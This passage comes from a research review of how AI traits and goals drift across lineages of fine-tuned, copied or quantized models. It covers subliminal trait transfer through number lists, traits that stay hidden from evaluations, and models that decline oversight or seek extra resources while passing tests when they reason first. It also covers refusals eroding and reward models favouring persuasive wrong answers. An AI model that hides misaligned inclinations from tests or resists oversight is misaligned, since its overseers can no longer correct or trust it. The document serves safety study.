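4. Ask the student for its favorite animal.

The student sometimes names cats far more often than before. It helps if teacher and student start from the same weights, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose fine-tuning has given the teacher weights that differ from the shared starting point by a small amount δ. This changes its outputs by about Jδ, where J is the table of slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. One training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's moves the student's weights by about

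η · Jᵀ(Jδ),

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and δ is η‖Jδ‖², which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject, including number lists, therefore tends to pull the student toward the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them. If the two models have unrelated weights, the argument fails. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found much weaker transfer between different models than between copies of the same one.

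Nief and colleagues show that the effect is also fragile. Qwen2.5-7B originally named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the rate was 1.0% with a rank-2 LoRA adapter, 50.4% with rank 32 and 22.0% with rank 256. Training all the weights removed the effect, and removing the system prompt lowered the rank-32 rate to 12.9%. They call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA. This is reasonable for the open models they tested, but developers use LoRA so widely that the effect could still matter.

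Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, extended the chain to ten generations. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 90 examples that made it prefer owls, then had it write number lists. They filtered the lists and trained a fresh copy of the original on them. That copy wrote the lists for the next one, and so on. In three such lineages, the share of answers to questions about animals that mentioned owls was:

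| Model | Answers mentioning owls |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0% |
| First teacher | 100% |
| Generation 1 | 55.6% |
| Generation 10 | 21.1% |

After the first step, the trait lost about 10% of its remaining strength per generation on average, and the losses were getting smaller. Ten generations aren't enough to tell whether the trait would eventually disappear.

The trait also became harder to detect. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation models mentioned owls in none of their 180 answers, but their activations were still shifted in the same direction as the teachers'. When they added this shift to the original model's activations, that model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, again with no system prompt. A test in the wrong context can therefore completely miss a trait that a lineage still carries.

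The survival rates are probably too high, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because many of their replies passed the filter. The share of replies that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% across eight teachers that differed only in random seed. In another lineage, the teacher wrote mostly text instead of numbers, so few replies were left to train on and the trait disappeared.

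### Training on a predecessor's outputs

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that a trait openly present in ordinary training data usually does not grow from one generation of models to the next. They gave models one of seven traits, including misalignment, flattery and superstitious optimism, and trained each generation on text from the one before. When every generation started from the original weights, the trait usually held steady or faded. In training on documents, it grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 runs.

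Those exceptions depended on small details. One model became steadily more superstitious when its first generation trained on 24 examples, but the trait almost disappeared with 26. In the runs where a trait grew, the writing usually deteriorated, in one case into strings of emojis.

Traits grew reliably only when each generation started from the previous one's weights and the researchers used preference training, which raises the probability of a chosen answer relative to a rejected one. The chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected answers from the original model, so every round pushed away from the original in much the same direction, which is the case where errors add up as kσ. When each round started from the original weights instead, the growth mostly disappeared. The experiment relies on the strong assumption that users always prefer the newest model's manner, but it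 shows one way a lineage can drift quickly.

A lineage can also become less safe while training itself on useful tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied models that invent coding problems and learn by solving them. They tested two 7-billion-weight Qwen models every 10 steps over 200 steps, and the share of safe replies to harmful requests trended downward throughout. The problems and rewards had nothing to do with harmful requests. One of the two was a base model without a developer's usual safety training, so its decline is weaker evidence of how well refusals last once a model has been trained to give them.

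A model's behavior can drift even if its weights don't change. Shao and colleagues gave a 480-billion-parameter coding model a memory of strategies from its past work, and its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. A perfect copy of that system, including its memory, would have the same lower refusal rate.

### Direct tests of goal stability

There seem to be no published direct tests of whether a model's long-term goals survive rounding or random noise. Most studies of altered models measure refusals or stated values, which are indirect measures of goals. A model can refuse dangerous requests and still pursue bad outcomes when it works alone, and it can state values it doesn't act on.

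The closest direct test is Kaplan's, which uses fine-tuning. It asks models what they would do if they could gain more resources or influence than a task needs, and whether they would accept being stopped or modified. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share with subtly harmful answers. The table shows the change in aligned answers, in percentage points, compared with a model trained only on correct advice:

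| Share of harmful answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines extra resources, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −12.1 |
| Declines extra resources, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −42.9 |
| Accepts oversight, reasoning off | −1.7 | −2.8 | −10.1 | −17.2 |

Reasoning before answering hid most of the change. The model trained on 75% harmful advice looked normal when it reasoned first, but much more self-interested when it answered directly. Kaplan found that replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler still hid perhaps half as much of the change as real reasoning did. If developers test each generation with reasoning on, they could keep copies whose inclinations have already changed.

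Training on correct advice barely changed either disposition. With reasoning on, the share of answers that declined extra resources went from 95.6% to 96.6%, and acceptance of oversight went from 91.4% to 88.5%. This is reassuring about one round of harmless fine-tuning but less so about many successive rounds, because the test can reliably detect only shifts of at least about 3 points in the first measure and 6 in the second. A 2-point shift would usually go unnoticed in one generation, but ten such shifts in the same direction would add up to 20 points.

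Other evidence suggests that harmless training moves a model's character only a little. *Objective Matters* (2026) measured Llama 3.1 8B's agreement with statements expressing narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy during training on school math. With small and medium amounts of training, most shifts were too small to distinguish from chance. Two training methods, one of which penalizes changes in the model's predictions, produced almost no shift even with more data.

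The closest evidence on whether rounding changes a model's goals is weak, because it concerns opinions and style. *Quantization Amplifies Determinism, Not Bias* (2026) found that rounding did not increase stereotyped answers in models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights. Rounding did make the smallest model's content less varied, and it led the two larger models to use 12 to 19% more em dashes.

A model's stated intentions may be a better proxy for its goals than they seem. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models described themselves as more harmful after training that made them misaligned, and as less harmful after retraining. But nobody trained those models to hide their intentions, and a model with a reason to conceal a goal might not report it.

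### Robustness for good and bad goals

Small random errors are as unlikely to repair a bad goal as to corrupt a good one, so robustness alone doesn't make a lineage of copies trustworthy. If someone made 100 slightly noisy copies of Kaplan's 75% model, they would probably all give self-interested answers with reasoning off and pass the test with reasoning on. In the noise tests on emergent misalignment, the broadly bad disposition withstood noise better than the narrow habit did.

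On the other reading, tolerance of random errors hardly matters, because directed changes are so much more effective. Chen and colleagues' shortest fine-tune moved the weights about 71 times as far in its own direction as noise with σ = 0.001 typically does, so it would take about 5,000 noisy copies to move the weights that far in the same direction by chance. If so, the training data would determine nearly all of the drift in goals in a lineage that is fine-tuned even occasionally.

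Both readings can be true of the same lineage, and random errors can become directed ones when developers round the reward models they use in training. Shewale and colleagues gave rounded reward models 1,260 math problems, each with one correct solution and three persuasive wrong ones. In reward models with fewer than 8 billion weights, one 4-bit method caused 146 changes from the correct solution to a wrong one and 54 in the other direction. A model trained on those judgments would learn to be a little more persuasive and a little less correct, and each later generation trained with the same reward model would be shifted the same way. In a second family of reward models, a different 4-bit format had the opposite effect, so a developer can't predict the direction of the shift without testing the particular copy.
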